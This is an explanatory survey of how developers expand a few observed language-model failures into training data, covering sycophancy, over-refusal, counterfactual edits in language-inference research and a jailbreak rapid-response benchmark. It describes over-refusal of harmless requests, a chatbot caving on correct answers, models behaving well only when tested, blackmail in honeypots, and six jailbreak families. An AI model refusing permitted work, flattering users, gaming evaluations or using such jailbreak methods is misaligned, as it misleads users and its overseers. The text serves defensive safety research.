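# Turning a Few Discovered AI Failures into Broad Training Data for Safety Fixes

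## From one observed failure to a training set

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies test these models before release, but misbehavior still turns up. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users or follow a harmful request because someone put it in a story. Often the developer has only a few conversations that show the problem. Correcting it by further training usually takes many more examples, so developers make the rest, mostly by having a language model write them. The corrected model may then handle those examples well but still misbehave everywhere else.

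An *exposed failure* is a misbehavior that developers, testers or users have observed in a model. A developer can use an observed case, called the *seed example*, to generate more training examples with a language model, called the *generator model*.

We use one invented example throughout. A user asks a chatbot whether 1900 was a leap year. The chatbot says no, which is correct because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The user replies, "Hm, I don't think so. Are you sure?" The chatbot apologizes and says that 1900 was a leap year after all, even though the user gave no reason. Researchers call this habit of siding with the user *sycophancy*.

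Real models do the same. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and gave no reason. With room for a full reply, the three models in that test dropped between 4% and 20% of their right answers, depending on the model and the question set. The easiest remedy is an instruction, so Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason. In a test with short replies, the share of right answers it dropped went from 7.9% to 7.3%, which is no measurable change. The remaining option is to change the model itself.

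### How further training changes a model

A model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the developer supplies prompts, each with a response to imitate, and adjusts the weights until those responses become more probable. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the quantity that training drives down as

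$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y* is the response to imitate, and π_θ(y* | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that response. For the chatbot, x is the conversation up to the user's objection, and y* is a polite reply that explains the rule about 400 and keeps the answer. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own replies instead of imitating y*, a scoring rule gives each reply a reward, and training raises the average reward. For the chatbot, the scoring rule could give 1 to any reply that ends on the right answer and 0 to the rest.

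Neither method lets the developer specify the intended lesson. The leap-year conversation fits several lessons equally well: keeping a correct answer when the user objects without a reason, never giving in about leap years, or writing this particular paragraph after "Are you sure?" Training examples rule out only the lessons that don't fit them, so a thousand copies of one conversation rule out no more than one copy does.

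Lin and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model had learned to ignore part of its prompt because that part never varied in training. They trained it on 3,981 positions from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, each paired with the right move. The training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right, and the model then solved 98% of puzzles with such prompts. When the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, it solved none. But when the researchers scored its answers to the renamed prompts by the old names, its success rate was 93%, which showed that it could still play but was ignoring the new names.

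Giving each training example its own four random words for the moves fixed this, and the retrained model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with move names it had not seen before. But it did not get better at harder puzzles, and its success rate on a larger grid with two boxes fell from 19% to 9%. Adding written-out reasoning to the training answers while keeping the varied names raised that rate to 40%.

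Researchers disagree about whether SFT is especially prone to narrow learning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model to navigate streets by compass directions and tested it on "left" and "right". SFT lowered its accuracy on the unfamiliar directions from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as clear evidence for RL. The Sokoban result makes it look less clear, since SFT with varied names beat Lin and colleagues' RL comparison, which reached 55% to 76% under new names. However, Lin and colleagues tested only two games and two models.

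The length of training also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. On a card game, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that performance on unfamiliar inputs peaked early in SFT and then fell, while performance on familiar inputs kept improving. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions to math problems. Performance outside mathematics dipped, recovered, and ended well above its starting point after eight passes through the data, though weaker models gained little from the same data. In both cases, a developer who tracked only the score on familiar prompts would see it rise and miss the changes on unfamiliar ones.

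A few examples can change a model's behavior broadly. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a single example, picked from 10,000 candidates, to restore refusals in models whose safety had been damaged by further training. This probably worked because the models already knew how to refuse and only needed to be returned to that behavior. Narrow training can also cause broad harm. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on "emergent misalignment", in which training on bad examples from one narrow subject made models behave badly far outside it. Developers therefore have to test how far the effects of training have spread.

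### A ladder of tests

An *item-level patch* works on the observed examples and close copies of them, and little beyond. A *distribution-level fix* holds across the whole range of situations in which the failure could occur. These are the two ends of a scale, and most fixes land somewhere between. A ladder of tests, each a step further from the seed example, shows roughly where:

1. The same prompt: the question about 1900, with the same objection.
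2. A rewording: "That looks wrong to me, could you check?"
3. A new topic: the chatbot has correctly said that sound travels faster in water than in air, and the user doubts it.
4. A new kind of pressure: the user claims to teach astronomy, or says that everyone at work disagrees.
5. A new format, such as tool use: the chatbot is filling in a calendar file through a piece of software, and a comment in the file insists that February 1900 needs a 29th day.

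Passing the original prompt after a repair is weak evidence that the failure is fixed. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a small model that learned to produce a new tool-use format after a repair, but was largely reciting from memory when tested on 269 prompts from its own training data.

Even rewording an objection needs care. "Are you sure? I had it down as a leap year" looks like a paraphrase of the original objection, but it also gives the chatbot a rival answer, so *Not One Belief* (2026) treats the doubt and the rival answer as separate influences. Pressure also comes in many varieties. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) has stock phrasings for gentle, informative, personal and authoritative objections ("My teachers always said..." is a personal one), and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scripts four escalating tiers of rebuttal, with material such as a justification and a journal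 citation.

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test uses inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, so whether a test is OOD depends on the training set. The astronomy teacher example is OOD for a model trained only on doubts from users who claimed no expertise, but not for one trained on a hundred claimed experts.

The usual score is the *safety failure rate*, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the unwanted behavior. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) uses it to judge an automated system that repairs sycophancy and other failures. The score depends heavily on the mix of prompts. For example, a patched model that always passes on the same prompt and on rewordings but always fails the other three tests has a failure rate of 60% with 20 prompts per test. With 90 rewordings and 10 prompts from the harder tests, the same model's failure rate is 10%.

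Some failures rarely appear in ordinary chat, so evaluators test for them with a *honeypot evaluation*, a staged scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. When the scenarios resemble the training data, a good score may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports a model that scored near zero on blackmail after training on synthetic honeypots but still misbehaved in situations very different from them. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave well only during the test.

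### Four ways to expand the seed

A *paraphrase* changes the wording but keeps the situation and the correct answer. A generator model can write a thousand paraphrases of the leap-year conversation, with users who are more polite, more curt, or make typing errors. Nobody has to check the correct answer again, because it is the same as in the seed.

*Counterfactual variation* makes a small edit that changes the correct answer. Changing 1900 to 2000, with everything else the same, makes the chatbot's first "no" wrong and the user's objection justified, so the chatbot should concede. A model that has learned only to hold its position after "Are you sure?" will fail this example, which makes the pair useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a method for testing earlier language software, already distinguished "invariance" tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, from "directional expectation"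 tests, where an edit should change the output in a known way.

In *scenario generation*, the developer describes the failure, for instance "the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects without new information", and has the generator model write new situations that fit the description, such as a customer disputing a correct invoice total or a programmer insisting that a working function has a bug. This shifts the effort to the answers, because someone or something must now determine whether the invoice really was correct.

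*Adversarial data synthesis* starts from the partly repaired model. The developer searches for new inputs on which it still fails, trains on them, and repeats the process. For example, the chatbot might now keep its answer when strangers or experts push back, but abandon it when the user mentions being about to lose a job over it. That conversation goes into the next round of training. This method needs a reliable way to recognize failures, because the search will also turn up cases that the judge mistakes for failures.

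### The arithmetic of coverage

Examples can differ in topic, wording, type of pressure, format and tool access, and each of these is an *axis of variation*. If the developer chooses 5 topics, 4 kinds of pressure and 3 formats, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. The seed example (calendars, gentle doubt, plain chat) and all 1,000 of its paraphrases fall into one combination, leaving the other 59 empty. If the developer instead spread 1,000 examples evenly across all 60 combinations, each would have 16 or 17.

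Software testers use a finer measure, described by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*: the proportion of possible combinations of two values, three values and so on that a set of tests covers. Here there are 20 pairs of topic and pressure, 15 of topic and format and 12 of pressure and format, 47 in all. The paraphrases cover 3. Twenty well-chosen examples can cover all 47, with one example for each pair of topic and pressure and the formats varied so that each appears with every topic and every pressure. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues applied this kind of measure to machine-learning data in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used it on images of handwritten digits to pick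 test sets that challenge a model.

The count is a crude guide, because a model may generalize from invoices to grammar without any training on grammar, and every broad fix relies on some generalization of this kind. Paraphrases also have some value, since they vary the wording, which this grid leaves out. The more serious limit is that a grid includes only the axes its designer thought of. Adding six languages would turn the 60 combinations into 360, but the larger grid would still leave out a user who objects ten times in a row.

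### Why the training set needs harmless cases

A chatbot that never changes its answer would pass all five tests on the ladder, but it would also reject valid corrections. *Don't Blame The Preferences* separates the two effects of a rebuttal, counting flips from a right answer to a wrong one as regressive and flips from wrong to right as progressive.

Lee measured both. The objection that made models drop 4% to 20% of their right answers also led them to repair 34% to 50% of their wrong ones. If a is the share of first answers that were right, k the share of those that the model drops, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs, accuracy after the objection changes by

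$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Qwen3-4B initially answered 85.9% of a set of science questions correctly (a). When challenged, it corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers (c) and abandoned 3.6% of its right ones (k), a gain of 7.0 points and a loss of 3.1. When Lee suppressed caving by directly altering the model's internal activity, in a test without room for reasoning, caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but correction also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. In *Not One Belief*, by contrast, empty challenges turned right answers wrong and did not correct wrong ones. Reply length may account for part of the difference, since on a general-knowledge test Lee's Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its errors in replies of up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) but only 12% when limited to 96.

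The same problem is better known from harmful requests, where it is called *over-refusal*. The model refuses or hedges on harmless requests, and evaluators measure this as a false positive rate. The remedy is the *benign counterpart*, a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one and should get a normal answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* how much this resemblance matters. They had a model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, so that a request for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A chatbot trained only on refusals refused all of the rewrites.

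Adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions to the training barely helped, and the chatbot still refused 96% of grade-school math problems. When 248 rewrites replaced those instructions, it refused 1%. It also complied with somewhat more harmful requests, 2% to 8% on three test sets compared with at most 1.4%, and still refused more than half of the prompts in two collections of harmless requests that look harmful. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but this method could hardly explain the gap between 96% and 1%.

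The model being fixed can write the answers to such prompts itself. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes harmless prompts that look like attacks, draws four replies to each from the model, and keeps one that is not a refusal as the training target. For the leap-year chatbot, the equivalent is a prompt in which the user objects and is right, and the counterfactual edit from 1900 to 2000 has already produced one.

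### When a narrow fix is enough

Some failures are narrow. For example, one string of characters makes a model print its hidden instructions, or one training exercise has a loophole that lets the model mark its own work correct. Fixing that one case solves the problem, and a broad training set would add work and new chances of over-refusal for no benefit. A patch can also help while an attack is spreading and developers are preparing a better fix.

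A developer can test whether a failure is part of a wider problem by seeing whether a small change brings it back. If swapping two words in the string reopens the exploit, the problem is wider than that string. If the chatbot had got 1900 wrong unprompted, a few examples about century years would probably have been enough. But it answered correctly and then changed its answer when the user objected, and users can object on any topic.

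## Counterfactual edits in language inference

The change from 1900 to 2000 in the leap-year conversation and the benign counterpart of a harmful request are both counterfactual edits. The earliest careful tests of training on such edits date from 2019 to 2023 and used models much smaller than today's chatbots. Most of these models were classifiers, which choose a label for a text instead of writing a reply, so their scores may not carry over to current systems. The experiments are still useful because the researchers could control exactly what varied between training and testing.

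Most of them used *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example with the premise "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." The hypothesis follows from the premise, so the label is *entailment*. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis changes the label to *contradiction*. A hypothesis that could be true or false, such as "The children eat pizza every week", is labeled *neutral*.

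SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI) are two large collections of such pairs. SNLI contains sentences about everyday scenes, while MNLI draws on a more varied set of ten text sources.

### Training on the failures themselves

By 2018 researchers had built "stress tests", sets of pairs on which trained models did badly. One set added the empty phrase "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true". In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models trained on MultiNLI, trained them further on up to 1,000 examples from one stress test, and tested them on other examples from the same test.

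On the two sets with empty phrases, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between one model's stress-test and ordinary scores. Further training barely helped with misspelled words. On a set about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell substantially.

The result on numbers looked too good, since a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, none of which requires reading the numbers, correctly label 82% of the 7,596 examples in that set. The rules label an example as contradiction if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", neutral if the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, and entailment otherwise.

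The test could not catch this kind of shortcut because its examples were made the same way as the training examples. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) built a test that could. They took sentences from MultiNLI, replaced parts of each with blanks, and paid workers to fill the blanks, which produced hundreds of variants of each original. One set covered comparisons of numbers, such as whether a table with three apples on it holds more than two. The other covered the grammatical switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him".

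After ordinary training on MultiNLI, BERT, a widely used language model of the time, correctly answered 84.7% of MultiNLI examples but only 39.8% of the number examples and 50.8% of the grammar examples. Further training seemed to fix both problems. With 10,000 number examples, the model appeared to have learned the comparisons, and training on up to 4,000 grammar examples raised its accuracy on contradictions from about zero to 90%.

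Rozen and colleagues then trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 training examples and had stopped rising. They suspect that the model had mostly memorized particular pairs of numbers. New sentence structures caused little trouble, with a gap of at most 3.2% after 3,000 examples.

The grammar set showed the opposite pattern. The model handled verbs it had not seen in training, but it did worse on long, complicated sentences when trained on short, simple ones than when trained on complicated ones. So the kind of variety the training data needs depends on the failure. A developer who varied only sentence structure in the number set could write 20,000 examples without fixing the problem.

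### Paying people to flip the label

Ordinary training data also contain shortcuts. A classifier given only the hypotheses in SNLI, without the premises, labeled 69% of the pairs correctly, about twice the rate of always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the wording of a hypothesis often indicates its label. Hypotheses with words such as "no" and "never" are usually labeled as contradictions.

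To break such shortcuts, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit texts so that a different label became correct, while keeping them coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. For each of about 1,700 SNLI pairs, workers edited the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise, producing about 6,600 edited pairs. The same hypothesis now appeared with different labels, so its wording alone no longer revealed the label. After training on the original and edited pairs together, the accuracy of the classifier that saw only hypotheses fell from 69% to 44% on unedited pairs.

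The table shows how BERT did after training on three of these sets. The scores are percentages of correct labels.

| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with edited premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 |
| 8,300 pairs, originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 |

Training on the edits, rather than on the same amount of ordinary data, raised scores by 20 points on edited pairs and lowered them by about 4 on ordinary ones. But the edited test pairs came from the same collection effort as the edited training pairs, so this test had the same weakness as the stress tests. Kaushik and colleagues did better with film reviews, which workers had edited from positive to negative or the reverse, and tested the resulting models on other kinds of text. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on 3,400 original and edited film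 reviews, against 80.0% after training on 3,400 unedited ones. The advantage was about 4 points on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the equivalent test for language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on three sets: 8,300 original and edited pairs combined, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs alone. They then tested on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from quite different sources. Training on the combined set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

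Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how varied the wording was. They counted distinct 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words) and found 21,500 in the originals, 42,500 in the edited set and 60,200 in the ordinary set. Adding edits roughly doubled the count and improved accuracy, and they suggest that the greater variety alone may explain the gain. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three data sets, and the ordinary set had about 40% more distinct 4-grams than the edited set without scoring noticeably higher. Counting phrases is also a crude way to measure variety. Later researchers have used other measures, such as the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains.

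On hypotheses ending in "and false is not true", the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, probably because the edits had strengthened the link between negative words and contradiction. Joshi and He later found that, among hypotheses with a negative word, contradictions made up a larger share of the edited data than of the originals. Training on the edited data lowered accuracy on the "and false is not true" test from 57.5% to 49.6%, and on MultiNLI examples in which a negative word does not signal a contradiction from 63.3% to 55.7%. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, and workers who do this often enough create a new shortcut while removing others.

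Huang and colleagues concluded that crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one. A developer who has just found a new failure is in a different position, because they have no stock of ordinary examples of it and must either edit the seed or write new scenarios.

### Why editing one clue hides the others

Joshi and He offer an explanation for these mixed results. Suppose the training data contain the pizza example and its edited version, with "eating" in one hypothesis and "drinking" in the other. Every other word appears once with each label, so a simple word-counting classifier gives those words zero weight and relies on the verb alone. The hypothesis "The three children near the lady are eating something" is a contradiction, since there are two children, but the classifier predicts entailment because of the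 word "eating." Without the edited example, it might have learned to use the number as well.

They make the argument precise with a small linear model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and three groups of features, which are numbers describing the text. The features x₁ are genuine clues that the editors change, such as the verb. The features x₂ are genuine clues that the editors leave alone, such as the number of children. The features x_s are misleading clues, which go with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Each group has an average that depends on the label, plus random noise:

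$$x_i \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_i,\, I), \qquad i \in \{1, 2, s\}$$

The model predicts the label as a weighted sum of the features, and training picks the weights that minimize squared error. On unedited data, all three groups of features predict the label, so all three get some weight, including the misleading one.

An edit flips the label and moves x₁ to the average for the new label, but leaves x₂ and x_s where they were. If half of the training set consists of originals and half of edits, the average product of label and feature is

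$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1 = \mu_1$$

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_s] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s = 0$$

In each line, the first half comes from the originals and the second from the edits. The edits are meant to produce the zero for x_s, since training now gives the misleading clue no weight. But the genuine clue x₂ gets a zero for the same reason, because nothing in the data distinguishes an irrelevant clue from one the editors never changed.

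The leap-year chatbot could fail in the same way. If every counterfactual pair flips the answer by changing the year, the model can learn to rely only on the year. It may then ignore the word "Julian" in a question about the Julian calendar, in which 1900 was a leap year.

Whether incomplete edits are worse than no edits depends on how much they leave out. Let a be the share of the genuine signal that sits in the edited features (a = ‖μ₁‖², with ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² = 1), and suppose the misleading signal is as strong as all the genuine signal combined. Joshi and He test on data where the misleading clues are unrelated to the label, and they measure error as the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses every genuine clue and no misleading ones. Training without edits then gives an error of 1/6.

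Their Proposition 1 puts the threshold at about 0.767, so that incomplete edits do more harm than good whenever a is smaller. That number is wrong because of a slip in the proof. For any given label x₁ and x₂ vary independently, but across the whole data set they rise and fall together, because the averages of both depend on the label. In the appendix, Joshi and He leave out the term for this correlation. With the term restored, the error after incomplete edits is

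$$\ell = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

This is larger than 1/6 exactly when a is below 1/2. So in this model edits help once they cover half of the genuine signal, not three quarters, and the general argument still holds.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, found the same effect with another kind of linear classifier and named it "myopia". They compare the direction of the learned weights with that of the ideal weights, and their formula also gives a threshold of one half when the two signals are equally strong. More generally, if the misleading signal is s times as strong as the genuine one, edits help when

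$$a > \frac{1}{1+s}$$

The edits need to cover only a fifth of the genuine signal if the misleading clues are four times as strong as the genuine ones, but four fifths if the misleading clues are a quarter as strong. Real text does not divide into such neat groups, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, so these fractions show only the direction of the effect.

### Testing one kind of edit at a time

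Joshi and He then checked whether real edits have this effect. Using a set of rules, they sorted the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected into six types:

- replacing single words
- inserting words
- deleting words
- replacing a short phrase
- changing a quantity
- adding or removing a negation

The edit types were very uneven in size, with 2,760 examples of phrase replacement and 200 of negation, so only the three largest were used for training. Each training set had 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type. The baseline was 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The columns are the types of edit in the test examples.

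| Trained on | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited data | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacement | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacement | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions, over 4 points better than a baseline trained on unedited data, but 55.0% on negations, 14 points worse than the baseline. It also beat the baseline on deletions, which makes sense if a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Phrase replacement transferred best, and Joshi and He think this is because it is a broad category that overlaps with the others.

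These gaps are somewhat uncertain. The negation test has only 80 examples, so 14 points is about 11 examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on insertions still did worse on negations than training on unedited data (57.8% against 66.8%). But training on word replacements, which in the table lowers accuracy on every type except its own, now beat unedited data on all six types. The evidence of harm therefore comes mainly from insertions.

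On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the harm was smaller and some edits transferred well. In these tests, 683 edits of one type replaced part of a training set of 9,427 examples. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on them from 65.8% to 77.4%, and on quantity changes from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negations raised accuracy on them by 10 points but lowered it on word and phrase replacements by 2 to 3 points.

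The harm also shrinks when edits are a small part of the data. In another language inference test, Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits. The model trained with insertions matched the baseline on negations, at 77.3%, but its advantage on insertions shrank to less than one point. The ordinary data supplied the clues that the edits left out, but it also diluted the effect of the edits.

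### More kinds of edit, same number of examples

The next experiment is the most relevant to how much variety a fix needs. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples, again with 700 originals and 700 edits, and changed only the number of edit types. They started with insertions alone and added one type at a time, up to six. They tested each model on MultiNLI, which none of the models had seen in training. Accuracy rose with the number of types, even though each new type left fewer examples of the others. With all six types, training on the edited set gave higher accuracy than training on 1,400 unedited examples.

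This is good evidence that the number of edit types matters at a fixed data size, but the sequence started with insertions, which had transferred badly in the previous experiment. Part of the improvement may therefore come from replacing insertions with better types, such as phrase replacement, rather than from variety itself. Running the sequence in several orders would have separated the two effects.

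On MultiNLI, edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data with fewer than about 2,000 training examples, but above that, ordinary data did better. On BoolQ, adding more edited data worsened performance on unfamiliar questions. Joshi and He suggest that each ordinary example adds new clues, while further edits mostly repeat the same few types. BERT did about equally well when trained on edited or ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), but the stronger RoBERTa did worse with edited data (70.0% against 73.8%), perhaps because it could already learn from the rarer clues in ordinary examples.

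This agrees with the null result of Huang and colleagues, who also used RoBERTa. But Fan and colleagues found that edited data generally worked better than the same amount of ordinary data, except with an older type of network on language inference. All three groups used the edits from Kaushik and colleagues and tested on MultiNLI, so the disagreement probably comes from how they sampled the data and trained the models. The effect is unlikely to be large if such details can change its direction.

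Fan and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of a RoBERTa model trained on edited film reviews. One review began "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A model trained on ordinary reviews gave it a 99% probability of being positive, while the model trained on edits classified it as negative by a narrow margin. They found the same problem with other complicated sentences and attributed it to the editors, since people who make minimal edits tend to change words and leave sentence structure alone. In the linear model's terms, sentence structure was one of the clues in x₂.

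They tried to fix this by changing the training procedure but not the data. They added two penalties. The first discourages the model from relying on clues that work only in the original data or only in the edited data. The second encourages it to represent the two members of a pair alike, except in ways that affect the label. On MultiNLI this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 71.0% to 72.7%, a small gain compared with the differences between edit types.

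### Edits written by language models

A generator model makes edits easy to produce, but it can repeat the same patterns, as crowd workers do. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to write counterfactual versions of MultiNLI examples in two ways. In the first, GPT-3 got instructions and a few sample edits. In the second, a search program looked through about 7 million pieces of text for passages that might reverse the label, and GPT-3 got words from those passages to use in its edit.

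For the original hypothesis "My taxes are $135", the plain method produced "My taxes are not $135", and the method with search produced "My taxes are probably over $135." Across the whole set, word replacements and negations made up about 38% of the plain edits and 19% of those made with search.

Dixit and colleagues trained a classifier on the full MultiNLI training set plus about 9,500 edits, either plain or made with search. They tested it on HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat models that predict entailment whenever two sentences share most of their words. The classifier scored 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with the plain edits and 72.6% with the edits made with search. On the other tests, the edits made with search changed the score by about 2 points or less.

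Varied source text alone was not enough. When Dixit and colleagues replaced their specially trained search program with ordinary keyword matching, the HANS score fell to 60.5%, well below the score with no edits. The gains are surprising because a manual check of 100 examples found that about 40% of the edits made with search had the wrong label.

For film reviews, plain GPT-3 edits worked about as well as human edits. On a separate collection of review sentences, a model scored 84.6% when trained without edits, 88.2% with human edits, 88.4% with plain GPT-3 edits and 90.8% with edits made with search. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) also found machine-written edits useful for judging a text's sentiment. They did not require edits to be minimal, which made the language more varied. In some settings, their examples worked better than human edits.

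These studies used generators from 2022 or earlier, so counterfactuals written by the language models of 2025 and 2026 might give a different result. A stronger generator would probably make fewer labeling mistakes than GPT-3 did. But the argument from the linear model does not depend on which generator writes the edits. If a generator flips the answer in the same way every time, the clues it never changes will look irrelevant to a model trained on its edits.

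## A thousand imitations of one observed jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one prompt that a safety filter should have blocked and had a language model write a thousand more that the filter should also block, each with new wording and a new harmful request. This is roughly the reverse of a counterfactual edit, because the new prompts should still be blocked. They trained the filter on these prompts to test whether one observed attack was enough to stop others of its kind.

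The attacks were *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Nobody has found a complete defense against them, and attackers have broken some of the best defenses within hours of release. Peng and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened with image classifiers, where a decade of research on similar attacks brought little progress. They suggest that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to stop them all in advance.

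### Six families of attack

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six families of jailbreak:

- A second language model rewrites the request until the target model answers it.
- The request sits inside a harmless-looking writing or coding task.
- The user asks the model to adopt looser rules.
- The prompt contains many examples of a model answering harmful requests.
- The conversation leads up to the request over several turns.
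- The request is in code.

For each family, Peng and colleagues ran the attack on 100 harmful requests to get training examples and on 100 different ones to get a test set. They then altered each attack and ran it on 100 more. Depending on the family, they disguised the wording, changed the kind of task, added an instruction, lengthened the list of examples or used a different code.

The benchmark uses these altered attacks as its out-of-distribution (OOD) test. They are fairly close to the originals, since each keeps the basic trick of its family. The researchers chose the alterations themselves and did not adjust them to get past the repaired filters.

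The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind a filter called Llama Guard 2, a language model that reads each prompt and decides whether to block it. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, as judged by another language model.

### Making the imitations

For each attack family, Peng and colleagues gave a generator model, Llama 3.1 70B, one successful attack as a seed example and a different harmful request. The generator first summarized the attack's strategy and then wrote a prompt that used the same strategy for the new request. Models often refuse such work, so the researchers set up the task to prevent refusals. They made 1,000 attempts per family, spread evenly over the harmful requests.

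For the leap-year chatbot, an imitation of this kind would express the same gentle doubt about a different fact. It changes the topic and wording but keeps the kind of pressure and the format. Such imitations could fill 5 of the 60 combinations in the earlier grid, while paraphrases fill only one.

Many attempts to imitate the jailbreak failed. In one case the generator was supposed to ask how to build a bomb, but it asked how to build an emergency warning signal. The training set contained about as many imitations as there were attempts, so Peng and colleagues apparently kept such failures and labeled them as attacks. That could teach the filter to block a harmless request because of its phrasing.

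They mixed the imitations with an equal number of ordinary messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained the filter on the mixture for one pass. With all six families, the mixture contained about 12,000 prompts.

The filter blocks a prompt when its estimate of the danger exceeds a threshold. A filter can stop more attacks simply by blocking more of everything, so after training the researchers reset the threshold on the training data to keep the refusal rate the same as before.

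### Five defenses

Peng and colleagues compared the fine-tuned filter with four other ways of using the same imitations.

| Defense | How it uses the imitations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Trains Llama Guard 2 on them | Best on both the original and the altered families |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write a search pattern for each one, and blocks any prompt that matches | Strong on the original families, much weaker on altered ones |
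| Similarity classifier | Converts prompts to lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on these | Also much weaker on altered families |
| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming prompt | Lost less on altered families |
| Added reminder | Attaches a short text to the user's prompt that neutralized a similar attack before | Sometimes better on altered families than on the originals |

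With one observed example per family, the fine-tuned filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the original families and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. The text patterns also cut it more than 15-fold on the original families, but they were weak against altered attacks because a pattern matches particular wording, which an attacker can change. Of the five defenses, the patterns come closest to an item-level patch.

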